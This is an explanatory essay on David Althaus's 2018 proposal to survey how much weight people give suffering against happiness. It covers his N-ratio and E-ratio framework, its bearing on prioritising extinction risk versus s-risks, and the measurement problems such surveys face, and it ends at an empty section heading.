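# David Althaus on Descriptive Population Ethics and Cause Prioritization

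## The 2018 proposal and the question behind it

People who want to improve the long-term future can try to make sure that humanity survives, or they can try to keep the future from being terrible. Some measures, such as international cooperation, probably help with both. But no single measure is likely to be the best use of money for both goals, so anyone with a limited budget has to decide how much weight each goal deserves.

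In April 2018 the researcher David Althaus proposed a way to inform that decision in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Descriptive ethics is the empirical study of what people value, rather than what they ought to value. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Cause prioritization means deciding which problems to work on first. Althaus wanted to ask people how much good it would take to make up for a given amount of suffering, and then to consider their answers alongside their expectations about the future when choosing between the two ends.

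Althaus belonged to the circle of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then a charity based in Berlin. EAF's plans for 2018 covered three projects. It would build the movement in German-speaking countries, raise money for other charities, and run the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future and accounted for about a third of the provisional budget. The post gives an FRI address for anyone who wanted to collaborate. EAF moved to London in 2019 and renamed the institute the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. The old name had come to seem "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, according to EAF's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), and the foundation kept its own name only for its legal entities. Althaus sat on the renamed organisation's board until December 2021, according to the Center on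 Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*.

### Extinction and astronomical suffering

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity ceases to exist. Writers often use the wider term "existential risk", which also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

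An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The term was fairly new in 2018. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, had presented the idea at an effective altruism conference in Boston and called reducing such risks FRI's main focus. The usual scenarios involve settling space, because a civilisation spread over many star systems could contain vastly more minds than Earth does, and some of those minds could be miserable through cruelty, war or indifference. A future can count as an s-risk even if most of its population lives well. If 99% of an astronomically large population lives very well and 1% suffers greatly, that 1% would still suffer far more than everyone on Earth has so far. Some people would call such a future a triumph with a serious flaw, and others would call it a disaster.

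The post joined an existing debate about which of the two risks should come first. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2017) set out topics for a new research institute at Oxford. It started from long-termism, which it defined as the view that the value of present actions depends chiefly on their effect on the very long-term future. Effective altruists typically took this view to favour reducing existential risk, and extinction risk in particular. Greaves and MacAskill pointed out that this inference assumes the future will be good. They asked whether it might matter more to ensure that future civilisation is good, assuming it survives, than to ensure that it happens at all. They also asked whether people should worry more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about securing the best ones, either because the worst may be worse than the best are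 good or because fewer people may be working to prevent them.

Althaus quoted both questions near the start of his post. He had considered them before, and the agenda's reading list already included an essay on astronomical suffering that he had written with Lukas Gloor, a colleague at FRI. But the agenda also included a consideration in favor of preventing extinction. If humanity survives, later generations can decide with better knowledge what to do with the future, so even someone who cannot tell whether the future will be good may have reason to prevent extinction. The strength of that reason depends on who would decide and whether people today would be content to leave the decision to them.

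### What adding a person is worth

The choice depends on an older philosophical disagreement about whether, and when, the existence of additional people makes the world better. Philosophers have developed many positions on this, four of which come up repeatedly in the debate about extinction and suffering.

On the total view, or totalism, a population is better the more total welfare it has. The view therefore ranks 3,000 people with 5 units of welfare each (15,000 in total) above 1,000 people with 10 units each (10,000 in total). It ranks a million people with 0.1 units each (100,000 in total) above both, although their lives are barely worth living, and many philosophers consider this a serious objection to the view.

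The average view, or averagism, holds that a population is better the higher its average welfare. On this view, the population of 1,000 people with 10 units is better than the one of 3,000 with 5. But averagism also has the awkward consequence that if everyone alive is in torment at minus 10, adding more people in torment at minus 9 is an improvement, because it raises the average.

The intuition of neutrality concerns people whose lives would be good. According to this intuition, the world is neither better nor worse if a couple has a happy child whose existence makes no difference to anyone else.

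According to the asymmetry, the couple would still not make the world better by having a happy child, but they would make it worse by having a child who would live in constant agony.

These positions differ greatly on how bad extinction would be. A totalist counts the welfare of everyone who would otherwise have lived, so if the future would have been good on balance, the loss is immense. An averagist asks whether future lives would be better than the average life so far; a larger future population has no value in itself, though it would change the average more. Someone who holds the intuition of neutrality may still think extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but doesn't count the absence of future happy people as a further loss. The asymmetry gives suffering the highest priority of these positions. On this view, future miserable lives make the future worse but happy lives don't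 make it better, so a future in which almost everyone flourishes can still be worse than an empty one.

The four positions do not specify how to weigh happiness against suffering. A totalist has to combine the two to calculate a total, but two totalists can disagree about how much happiness outweighs an hour of severe pain. Althaus mainly hoped to measure this weight.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused values

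Earlier in 2018, Gloor had worked out what a strong concern with suffering implies for priorities in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He called a value system downside-focused if, given what is known about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Upside-focused value systems place great importance on bringing about very good futures, with vast numbers of people living well. Several views can lead to a downside focus, including the asymmetry, a belief that suffering weighs more than happiness, and a special concern for whoever is worst off. The label overlaps with suffering-focused ethics, a term Gloor had used in *The case for suffering-focused ethics* (2016) for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering.

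The qualification about what is known of the world matters because someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could still end up downside-focused if they thought the future likely to go badly and good outcomes hard to bring about. Someone who gives suffering somewhat more weight could end up upside-focused if they were optimistic enough. Knowing a person's values is therefore not enough to tell which kind of work they should support.

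Gloor illustrated the argument for a downside focus with two scenarios. In the first, life on Earth continues indefinitely much as it is now, with its present poverty, disease and factory farms. In the second, people or machines settle space, and the result is astronomical suffering with little or no happiness. He supposed that each has a 10% chance, and compared turning every future of the first kind into a paradise without suffering with making the second kind slightly less likely. If, for illustration, the first scenario contains one unit of suffering and the second a million, turning the first into a paradise removes a tenth of a unit in expectation. Cutting the chance of the second from 10% to 9% removes about 10,000 units. So if the aim is to reduce suffering, even a small reduction in the chance of the worst futures does far more than perfecting an ordinary one.

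The comparison depends on leaving out the happiness that paradise would create, and an upside-focused reader would object to that omission. According to Gloor, the two kinds of view disagree about the size of the gaps between outcomes. Upside-focused views see the largest gap between a paradise spread across many galaxies and everything else, while downside-focused views see it between astronomical suffering and everything else. An upside-focused view therefore ranks a near-paradise in which 1% of people live in constant misery close to the best outcome. A mildly downside-focused view ranks it about level with the world as it is, and a strongly downside-focused view ranks it well below that.

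His conclusions about extinction were more tentative. If humanity died out, nobody from Earth would settle space, and the suffering that settlement might cause would not occur. But most catastrophes short of extinction would only delay settlement. Gloor put the chance of mere delay at roughly 80 to 93% for large catastrophes involving nuclear war or engineered disease, and thought it more likely than not that a rebuilt civilisation would turn out worse than the present one. He judged work against such risks unpromising from a downside-focused perspective and possibly harmful, although it also makes the world more stable. The figures are his guesses, informed by conversations with others who had studied recovery from collapse, and he said he had not examined the question in much detail. He treated artificial intelligence separately. An advanced AI system with the wrong goals could cause human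 extinction and then settle space itself, so he thought work to give such systems acceptable goals would probably reduce both kinds of risk, but he warned that an attempt that nearly succeeded could turn out especially badly.

Gloor nevertheless wrote that people with downside-focused values should not increase extinction risks, and should look for ways to reduce suffering that people with other values can also accept. He regarded work to prevent extinction as part of a fair compromise, because so many people care about it. Such a compromise requires knowing roughly how common the different values are, and in early 2018 there was little good evidence about this.

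### What Althaus published

The post offered a framework for thinking about priorities and a plan for a survey. The framework uses two numbers. The N-ratio is how much more a person values reducing bads than increasing goods, and the E-ratio is how much more good than bad that person expects the future to contain. Effective altruists would answer a series of ethical thought experiments, and the plan was to estimate their N-ratios from the answers. Althaus thought individuals could use the results to examine their own priorities. He hoped the movement could use them to divide its resources and find compromises between people with different values.

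One section, which he told uninterested readers to skip, gave a more speculative reason to survey human values. It drew on the idea that people on Earth might cooperate with like-minded reasoners elsewhere in a very large universe, each side taking account of the other's values without any contact. Surveys of human values would then give weak evidence of what those distant reasoners want.

Most of the technical material was in four linked working documents. The first reviewed methods from health economics and experimental philosophy, with a long critique of the two academic studies Althaus considered most relevant. The second classified the ways thought experiments can vary. The third contained draft questions for the general public, which he warned might not suit effective altruists. The fourth considered existing psychological tests, such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, that a survey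 might include alongside the moral questions.

Althaus had not yet run the survey, so he had no results to report. He described the project as very much a work in progress and warned that parts of the documents no longer matched his latest thinking. He published the material then because he might set the project aside for several months and wanted others to be able to use it in the meantime.

Althaus wrote the post in the first person, and the framework is best read as his own. However, the Effective Altruism Foundation had adopted the underlying questions. Under the heading of descriptive population ethics, it planned for 2018 to study which views are common among the general public and within the movement, and how those views change as people learn more of the arguments. It also wanted to know whether anyone can measure such intuitions fairly and reliably. These plans do not commit the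 foundation to the two ratios or to any claim about what a survey would find.

Its interest did not last long in that form. By the end of 2018, Torges and Vollmer, in *Our plans for 2019*, described a research programme built around AI, decision theory and bargaining, and they listed Gloor's essay, but not Althaus's post, among the year's five notable publications. A year later, the Effective Altruism Foundation mentioned population ethics only in a list of topics that it considered very important but had left out of its main research agenda. In a later forum comment about the pull of neglected and intellectually exotic subjects, Althaus wrote that he thought he had spent too much time on certain topics, including descriptive population ethics.

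The project continued outside the foundation's plans. When a reader asked for news under the original post, Althaus pointed to work by David Moss and others at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He added that he was writing an academic paper with Lucius Caviola, Geoffrey Goodwin and Andreas Mogensen. The paper appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2022.

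## Two ratios and what they imply for priorities

In Althaus's examples, someone with an N-ratio (normative bads-to-goods ratio) of 100:1 thinks reducing bads is a hundred times as important as increasing goods, and someone with an N-ratio of 1:1 thinks the two are equally important. Someone with an E-ratio (expected goods-to-bads ratio) of 1000:1 expects the future to contain a thousand times as much good as bad. In the summary of *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus accidentally swapped the two descriptions, calling the N-ratio "goods-to-bads" and the E-ratio "bads-to-goods", but his examples make the intended meaning clear.

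The E-ratio compares expected amounts of good and bad, so an unlikely disaster can lower it a great deal. Suppose the future has a 99% chance of containing 1,000 units of good and 1 of bad, and a 1% chance of containing 1,000 units of bad and no good. The expected good is 990 units and the expected bad is about 11, so the E-ratio is about 90:1, even though the most likely future has a ratio of 1,000:1.

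According to Althaus, the more a person's E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the better they should expect the future to be, and the more they should favour work that mainly prevents extinction. The more their N-ratio exceeds their E-ratio, the more attractive it becomes to reduce s-risks, or to improve the future in other ways that don't affect the risk of extinction.

### Where the priority switches

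Althaus put this in words and a diagram, without a formula. The following algebra is a reconstruction. Let G be the amount of good and B the amount of bad that a person expects if humanity survives, so that E = G/B. Choose the units so that someone with an N-ratio of 1 thinks one unit of good makes up for one unit of bad. If extinction counts as zero, the value of survival is

G − N·B = B(E − N).

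Anyone whose E is greater than their N should therefore expect the future to be good on balance, but that doesn't settle what they should work on. Suppose E is 1,000 and survival is nearly certain. Raising the chance of survival by a small amount d is worth d·B(E − N), while cutting the expected bads by the same fraction d is worth d·N·B.

| N-ratio | Value of the future | Gain from raising survival by d | Gain from cutting bads by d |
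|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900B | 900dB | 100dB |
| 500 | 500B | 500dB | 500dB |
| 800 | 200B | 200dB | 800dB |
| 1,200 | −200B | −200dB | 1,200dB |

If E is 1,000, preventing extinction outweighs reducing suffering by nine to one at an N-ratio of 100, and the two tie at 500. At 800, reducing suffering outweighs preventing extinction by four to one, although a person with that ratio still thinks the future is good on balance. The priority switches when N passes half of E, where E − N equals N, which happens before N reaches E. So a person can be glad that humanity will probably survive and still have reason to spend their money on reducing suffering.

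The example assumes that the same money buys the same d in both cases. If the increase in survival it buys is ten times as large as the cut in bads it could buy instead, the switch moves up to an N-ratio of about 909. If the cut in bads is ten times as large, the switch moves down to about 91.

How one measures progress also matters. If the risk of extinction is 1%, removing a tenth of that risk raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. For someone with an N-ratio of 100, this is worth 0.9B, whereas removing a tenth of the expected bads is worth about 10B. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it is worth 18B and removing a tenth of the bads about 8B, so preventing extinction is again worth more.

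The same issue arises in a later model from the research organisation Forethought. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future will be if it does, measured as a share of the best feasible future. With illustrative values of 80% for survival and 10% for quality, an extra percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as one of survival. Closing 1% of the remaining gap in quality is worth 36 times as much as closing 1% of the gap in survival. The model assumes that the future is good on balance, and it combines goods and bads in a single number, so a person has to decide how to weigh them before using it. Forethought also concedes that if the case for improving the future fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort would achieve.

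Effective altruists had still not settled the matter in 2025. The proposition for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* that year was that, on the margin, reducing the chance of extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which humanity survives.

### Other options and uncertain forecasts

Althaus called his own reasoning "rather simplistic". He wrote that, besides tractability, people need to consider how neglected each problem is, what they are personally well placed to do, and the option value of leaving the decision to later generations. They can also trade with people who hold other values.

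He also left out work that affects neither extinction nor s-risks, such as efforts to make the very best futures more likely. Althaus noted that a person with a high E-ratio and a low N-ratio might do better to support those efforts than to prevent extinction. Under the reconstructed formula, increasing the expected goods by a fraction d is worth d·E·B, more than the same d applied to survival, because survival brings the bads along with the goods. Someone with a high N-ratio might likewise find a better way to improve the future than reducing s-risks.

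The E-ratio is very hard to estimate. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, points out that the accuracy of even expert political forecasts falls close to chance after about five years, while arguments for preventing extinction often depend on lives being good for millions of years. He considers the possibility that people have no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad, so that for every utopia there is an equally likely dystopia. In that case the expected value of the distant future is zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives of the people who would die in it. Most such work would then be less cost-effective than the best global health charities. Reducing s-risks is an exception, since preventing a terrible future is still valuable when an equally wonderful one is just as likely.

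Kruus's conclusion depends on the N-ratio, though he does not discuss this. If utopias and dystopias of equal size are equally likely, then E is 1, and the expected value is zero only for someone whose N-ratio is also 1. It is negative for anyone with a higher N-ratio.

The same is true of Kruus's milder scenario, in which people know a little about the future. He calculates that with 10^18 future lives at stake, a 50.01% chance of a good future is enough to give survival astronomical value. But if good and bad futures are equally large, survival has positive value for someone with an N-ratio of 2 only if the chance of a good future is more than two thirds. For someone with an N-ratio of 100, the chance must be more than 99%. Slight optimism about the future therefore supports preventing extinction only for people who give bads little or no extra weight.

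### Whose goods and whose bads

For a utilitarian who cares only about happiness and suffering, the two ratios compare just those two things. Most people also care about other things, such as love, knowledge, art and injustice. Althaus therefore argued that, if there are no objective goods and bads, the ratios always refer to a particular agent's values.

He gave an example of how one agent can look far more pessimistic than another even though they agree about what will happen and disagree only about which parts of it matter. Both agents have an N-ratio of 1:1, but the first has an E-ratio of 1000:1 and the second an E-ratio of 1:10. The first might be a utilitarian of the kind just described, and the second an AI that wants as many paperclips and as few spam emails as possible. Both could expect the future to contain a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam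 emails as paperclips.

People's values overlap more than that, so a large difference between two people's E-ratios probably reflects a disagreement about the future. Althaus thought that people with an unusually high or low E-ratio should suspect a bias, or wonder whether they have paid too little attention to other people's judgement. He was less sure that this applies to an unusual N-ratio, because it is unclear how far people should adjust their values towards other people's.

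He also suspected that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. There are probably more possible futures that at least 99.5% of people would consider extremely bad than futures that at least 99.5% would consider extremely good. If so, people with different ideals may find it easier to agree on what to prevent than on what to build. This is a reason to include reducing s-risks in a compromise, whatever the average N-ratio is.

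### Why ask what other people value

A person could estimate both ratios without asking anyone else, so a survey needs a separate justification. Althaus mainly proposed surveying effective altruists. He imagined a few hundred of them answering thirty ethical dilemmas, each time giving an equivalence number, which is the smallest amount of good that would make up for a stated amount of bad. A survey of the general public would serve different purposes.

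Althaus illustrated how the survey could help individual respondents by imagining someone who answers "infinite" to twenty of the dilemmas and gives extremely high numbers for the other ten. Unless this person is unreasonably optimistic about the future, they should probably prioritise s-risks over work that mainly prevents extinction, especially if they learn that most people with lower numbers already do so.

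A commenter objected that this is ordinary moral philosophy, not descriptive ethics. Althaus replied "Fair enough" and explained that he meant a well-designed questionnaire gets people to reflect on their views and their implications. The objection seems right about the reflection, which would be just as useful if nobody collected the answers. But a survey can also show people how their views compare with others', which they can't learn by reflection alone. The comparison is useful because happiness and suffering have no natural unit, so a number like 10,000 means little until one knows how others answered the same question. The comparison is still weak evidence about what to do, since people with lower numbers may prioritise s-risks because they are more pessimistic or think the work is more tractable.

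For the movement as a whole, Althaus suggested that the median or average equivalence number could inform how much money goes to each kind of work. The two can favour opposite priorities. Suppose five members have N-ratios of 1, 2, 10, 100 and 1,000,000, and all accept an E-ratio of 1,000 and the earlier example's assumption of equal tractability. The median is 10, which favours preventing extinction. The average is about 200,000, which favours reducing suffering, and it would be infinite if the last member had answered "infinite". If each member instead directed a fifth of the budget, four fifths would go to preventing extinction. Even with the survey results, the movement would still have to decide which of these methods is fair.

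The same commenter accepted that compromise within the movement makes sense, but saw nothing special about population ethics, since members also disagree about other moral questions that affect priorities. Althaus agreed that other questions matter, but thought the two ratios were comparatively important and worth considering for anyone who had spent little time on them. His view is plausible for people who focus on the long-term future, because the ratios can determine whether they want to prevent extinction at all. It is less persuasive for members who work on present-day poverty or animal farming, whose choices depend more on other questions.

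### Moral trade

The compromises Althaus hoped for could take the form of moral trade, which the philosopher Toby Ord had described three years earlier. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines it as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat, which he finds only slightly inconvenient, if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the deal makes the world better.

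Trade can also work between opponents. In another example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for it. Both would prefer that the $2,000 went to Oxfam, so they agree to send it there. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then expect the two original donations to have the same combined effect as $500 for their own side. They should therefore accept the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

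Effective altruists could make similar deals. If one donor plans to fund a campaign for settling space and another a campaign against it, both might prefer to fund work on international cooperation, which probably reduces both extinction risks and s-risks. A survey could show whether the movement has enough people on each side to make such deals worth looking for. But to agree on one, the donors would need to know what each would otherwise do with the money and how much each values the alternative, and neither can be inferred from an N-ratio.

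A trade also differs from a budget based on the median view. Both parties to a trade have to prefer it to what would happen otherwise, whereas a minority could do worse under such a budget than by spending its own money. Respondents who know that their answers will affect a budget also have a reason to exaggerate.

### What surveys of the public could add

The compromise that Gloor proposed over preventing extinction depends on what people outside the effective altruism movement want. A survey of a few hundred effective altruists is poor evidence of that, so surveys of the public are more relevant.

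Another commenter, Stijn Bruers, had a more unusual reason to study how common different views are. On the theory he favours, people choose for themselves the level of welfare above which their own existence counts as a benefit. People he calls totalists set it at zero, so creating a happy totalist makes the world better. Personalists set it as high as possible, so creating one is never a benefit, and it is a harm if that person would have preferred a different outcome. How bad extinction would be then depends on how many future people will hold each view, which Bruers proposed to estimate from the views people hold today. The estimate would be unreliable, because views may change greatly over thousands of years and whoever raises or designs future minds could influence which view they hold.

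### Cooperation with distant reasoners

Althaus's most speculative reason, which could support surveys of either group, comes from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The argument starts with a game in which twenty people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Whatever the others do, each player is $5 better off defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

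If the players know they all reason in nearly the same way, they will probably reach the same conclusion, so the realistic outcomes are that nearly everyone cooperates or nearly everyone defects. A player who cooperates doesn't cause the others to cooperate, but has reason to expect that they will. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Many philosophers reject it because they think a rational person should consider only what their choice causes. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% took the opposing side.

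On Earth, people usually have better evidence than their own choices about what others will do, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely matters here. But the universe may be so large that it contains many distant beings who reason much as some humans do but want different things. They can't communicate with anyone here, but if they care about what happens everywhere, events on Earth matter to them, just as events near them matter to people here. Suppose someone who cares only about suffering can either reduce it slightly or, with the same resources, do a great deal for other values. Choosing to promote the other values gives this person evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere, who need not be the ones this person helps, are likewise helping to reduce suffering.

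Althaus wrote that if most of the distant reasoners have high N-ratios, they would probably want people here to prioritise s-risks, but if their average N-ratio is very low, preventing extinction becomes more promising. He noted that many people seem to care little about whether alien civilisations flourish, but at least somewhat about whether aliens suffer. If the distant reasoners feel the same about humans, they would rather people here prevent terrible futures than build a human utopia. He advised readers to be very sceptical of this reasoning.

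Oesterheld suggests learning what the distant reasoners value by studying effective altruists and related online communities, because they are unusually open to this kind of reasoning. He also suggests studying humans in general, because so few people reason this way today. Neither group is a good sample, since today's enthusiasts may be unusual even among humans who will eventually accept the idea, and many of the distant reasoners could be artificial minds.

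The questions would also have to be about what people want for distant strangers, which can differ from what they want for themselves and those around them. In one study that Oesterheld describes, participants imagined how various social changes would affect society in 2050. Their support for a change depended most reliably on whether they thought it would make people more caring and moral, and a survey only about happiness and suffering would not measure that.

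A plainer introduction to the theory, CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, concedes that it is "far from clear" whether the idea has any practical implications. Researchers have since renamed it evidential cooperation in large worlds and continued to publish on it, but CLR's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL)* says the idea is not currently a research priority for the organisation.

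## How to measure the weight a person gives to suffering

In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus gives an example of a survey question. Respondents are asked to imagine that they can create a new world in which X people live in a utopia free of involuntary suffering, where everyone is extremely kind, intelligent and compassionate, but 100 other people suffer extremely. They then give the smallest X for which they would want to create this world.

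That number is the respondent's equivalence number. Someone who answers 10,000 wants a hundred utopian lives for every life of extreme suffering. But their N-ratio isn't necessarily 100:1, because the answer also depends on how they picture the two kinds of life. They may have answered 10,000 because they think the suffering is a hundred times as intense as the happiness and give equal weight to equal intensities, or because they think the two are equally intense and give suffering a hundred times the weight.

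Respondents may also count things the question leaves out. One commenter on the post would create the world even if X were zero, because it might contain other species whose existence would make it worthwhile. Althaus recognised that the final questions would have to describe both the utopia and the suffering in much more detail.

### What changes the answer

Althaus expected answers to depend on the wording even if the questions were more detailed. Someone who refuses to create a world with 100 tormented people might still want to preserve a world that already contains them.

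It also matters who suffers. A person who accepts an hour of agony in return for years of happiness benefits from the trade, but the 100 people in Althaus's example get nothing from the utopia around them. Respondents who demand a very large utopia may be objecting to this unfairness, which is different from giving suffering itself more weight.

The type of good matters too. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure would greatly value blissful computer programs, while many others would see no value in them. Althaus preferred to ask about human flourishing, which includes happiness, virtue and friendship, because most value systems treat it as good.

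A person may still give very different answers for different kinds of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of flourishing. If "many years" means ten, she wants about five million minutes of flourishing for each minute of torture, but only one minute for every 168 minutes of depression. Other people might make the opposite choices. Althaus concedes that researchers might need a separate ratio for each combination of suffering and happiness types.

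### Testing for a general tendency

The proposed survey of effective altruists would test whether a general N-ratio exists. Its thirty dilemmas would vary in the kind of suffering or happiness, its intensity and duration, and the number of beings involved. For each dilemma, the researchers would give every respondent a percentile rank. A rank of 90 means the respondent demanded more good than about 90% of the others. The researchers would then check whether people who rank high on some dilemmas, say the first fifteen, also tend to rank high on the rest.

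The table shows invented ranks for three respondents.

| Pattern | Respondent | Torture, creating a world | Depression, within one life | Chronic pain, preserving a world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General N-ratio | Ruth | 92 | 88 | 95 |
| General N-ratio | Omar | 55 | 47 | 60 |
| General N-ratio | Lin | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| No general N-ratio | Ruth | 92 | 20 | 50 |
| No general N-ratio | Omar | 55 | 90 | 12 |
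| No general N-ratio | Lin | 10 | 48 | 85 |

In the first pattern, Ruth always demands more good than most people and Lin always demands less, so one can guess how they would answer a fourth dilemma. In the second pattern, all three have an average rank near 50, and a person's answer to one dilemma does little to predict their answer to the next. If most of the few hundred respondents answered this way, it would refute the idea of a general N-ratio. The results could also fall in between, with answers about torture correlating with each other but not with answers about depression.

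Anna's choices alone don't determine her rank on each dilemma, because ranks compare her with other people. If most respondents treat torture and depression roughly as she does, she could have the same rank on both dilemmas even though her two exchange rates differ by a factor of almost a billion.

However, ranks can show that Ruth gives suffering more weight than Lin does, but not whether Ruth's N-ratio is 10 or 10,000, and her priorities may depend on that. A correlation could also arise because some people may tend to write large numbers. Researchers could test for this by reversing some of the questions, so that respondents state the largest amount of suffering that a fixed amount of happiness would make up for. People who give suffering great weight should then write small numbers.

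### When no number is enough

Some respondents will answer "infinite". If someone's N-ratio really is infinite, no finite E-ratio can exceed it. As long as they expect any suffering of the relevant kind, they should think the future is bad on balance, however much happiness they expect.

But people can have different reasons for this answer. Some may believe that no amount of happiness outweighs suffering this severe, although they would trade milder suffering. Others may think that each additional happy person adds less value than the one before, so that even an endless utopia has limited value. These people might accept the trade if one person suffered instead of 100. Still others may refuse to cause the suffering themselves. Follow-up questions with fewer victims, milder suffering or worlds that nobody chose to create could help distinguish these reasons.

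Early data suggest that such answers are common. In a 2001 review of negativity bias, the tendency of bad events to affect people more than good ones, the psychologists Rozin and Royzman describe a pilot with 14 college students. The students imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In return, either one other person would get ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, or ten people would get one minute each. None of the students would press it in either case. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer was 800, more than 13 hours. Only one student thought there was a number of people that would be enough.

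Rozin and Royzman called these data informal, and 14 students are far too few to represent anyone else. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Population ethical intuitions*, later published in *Cognition*, that the students' answers about the button state what they would be willing to do, not which outcome they considered better. A person can refuse to hurt a stranger for other people's pleasure and still think that a world with both the pain and the pleasure is better than one with neither.

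A small online survey from November 2015 avoided this problem by asking about trade-offs within one life. Reducing Suffering's *a small mechanical turk survey on ethics and animal welfare* reports that most respondents wanted many extra years of happy life to compensate for being on fire for one minute, and almost half would not accept the minute for any number of years. The survey was only a quick first test. Many people who would refuse any number of years presumably still accept a tiny risk of burning when they drive to see a friend, so either they ignore the risk or their real equivalence number is finite.

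### Happiness and suffering without a common unit

A more basic objection is that happiness and suffering may not have amounts that can be compared as a ratio. In *Measuring Happiness and Suffering* (2016), the philosopher Simon Knutsson considers what it would take to say that a group contains more happiness than suffering. If Ann's suffering counts as −2, and Ben, Chloe and Diana each have happiness of +1, the total is +1. But this sum is meaningful only if Ann's suffering is twice as great as Ben's happiness. Knutsson doubts that any fact makes it so, and notes that most economists reject this kind of measurement.

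One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure or displeasure that a person can notice. Knutsson objects that if Adam notices twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, Adam may just be better at telling his feelings apart. A perfect brain scanner wouldn't solve the problem either, because its designers would first have to decide which brain states count as equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

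Althaus agrees that there are probably no objective units of happiness and suffering, so he wants researchers to specify exactly what respondents are trading. The survey still makes sense without such units, because Ruth either would or wouldn't accept 100 lives of extreme suffering for the sake of 10,000 utopian ones, even if nobody can say how much happiness the utopia contains.

An N-ratio of 1:1, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, depends on a choice of unit just as much as one of 100:1. In a second essay from 2016, Knutsson imagines someone who thinks that a researcher's joy at a discovery she has worked for all her life is as great as the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide. Someone else replies that only a much greater happiness, perhaps one no human has ever felt, would match that misery. Both can say they give equal weight to equal amounts of happiness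 and suffering, while disagreeing about which amounts are equal.

The objection is a more serious problem for the separation between the two ratios. Althaus treats the E-ratio as a forecast, but if people's values influence how much suffering they see in a future, they also influence the forecast. A person who finds suffering especially bad could give a low E-ratio for that reason and then apply a high N-ratio to it, counting the same concern twice. To avoid this, respondents would have to forecast particular kinds of lives and use equivalence numbers for those same kinds. Ruth, for example, would ask whether the future will contain more than a hundred utopian lives for each life of extreme suffering. She would also need equivalence numbers for all other lives.

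Knutsson is also sceptical of a method psychologists use for traits such as intelligence, which is to assume the trait exists, measure it, and check that the results behave as expected. Althaus's correlation test is similar. In Knutsson's view, a measure that passes such a check may still be the wrong one to base moral decisions on. That is a fair limit on what effective altruists could conclude from the survey, though Althaus's immediate aim was to describe people's values.

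### Biased and unstable answers

People often pay too little attention to numbers, a tendency known as scope insensitivity. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people were willing to pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If respondents treat imaginary people the same way, someone might answer 10,000 whether 100 or 1,000 people suffer, which would imply an exchange rate of 100:1 in the first case and 10:1 in the second. People can also focus on proportions at the expense of totals. In another experiment, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although this effect shrank when they reflected.

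Respondents may also neglect how long an experience lasts, or fail to imagine what extreme suffering is like. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* lists related open questions, including whether a torture victim would relive the torture for any amount of good life, and whether people judge pain differently while they are in it and afterwards. If they do, researchers would have to decide which judgement to use.

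A person's answers may also change over years or even weeks, because of mood or further thought. Althaus thought the results would still be useful to people who have already reflected a great deal, and to those whose N-ratios are so high that only a large change would alter their priorities.

He conceded that many respondents might make up their numbers. But he thought that using made-up numbers is often better than making the whole decision arbitrarily, just as rough probabilities and cost estimates can improve other decisions. Knutsson offers some support for this. Made-up numbers are more transparent than an overall impression, and they can lead to conclusions that surprise the person who made them up, who then has to revise either the numbers or the impression.

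The reply is convincing for people who would otherwise go with a hunch. It is weaker for those who have carefully compared whole futures without using numbers, since their decisions aren't arbitrary. The numbers are also useful only if the likely errors wouldn't change the conclusion. In the earlier example with an E-ratio of 1,000 and equal tractability, the priority switches at an N-ratio of 500. Someone whose estimated N-ratio varies between 5 and 50 depending on how the question is worded should prioritize preventing extinction in every case. If the estimate varies between 100 and 10,000, they mainly learn that they haven't made up their mind.

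### Early surveys about creating people

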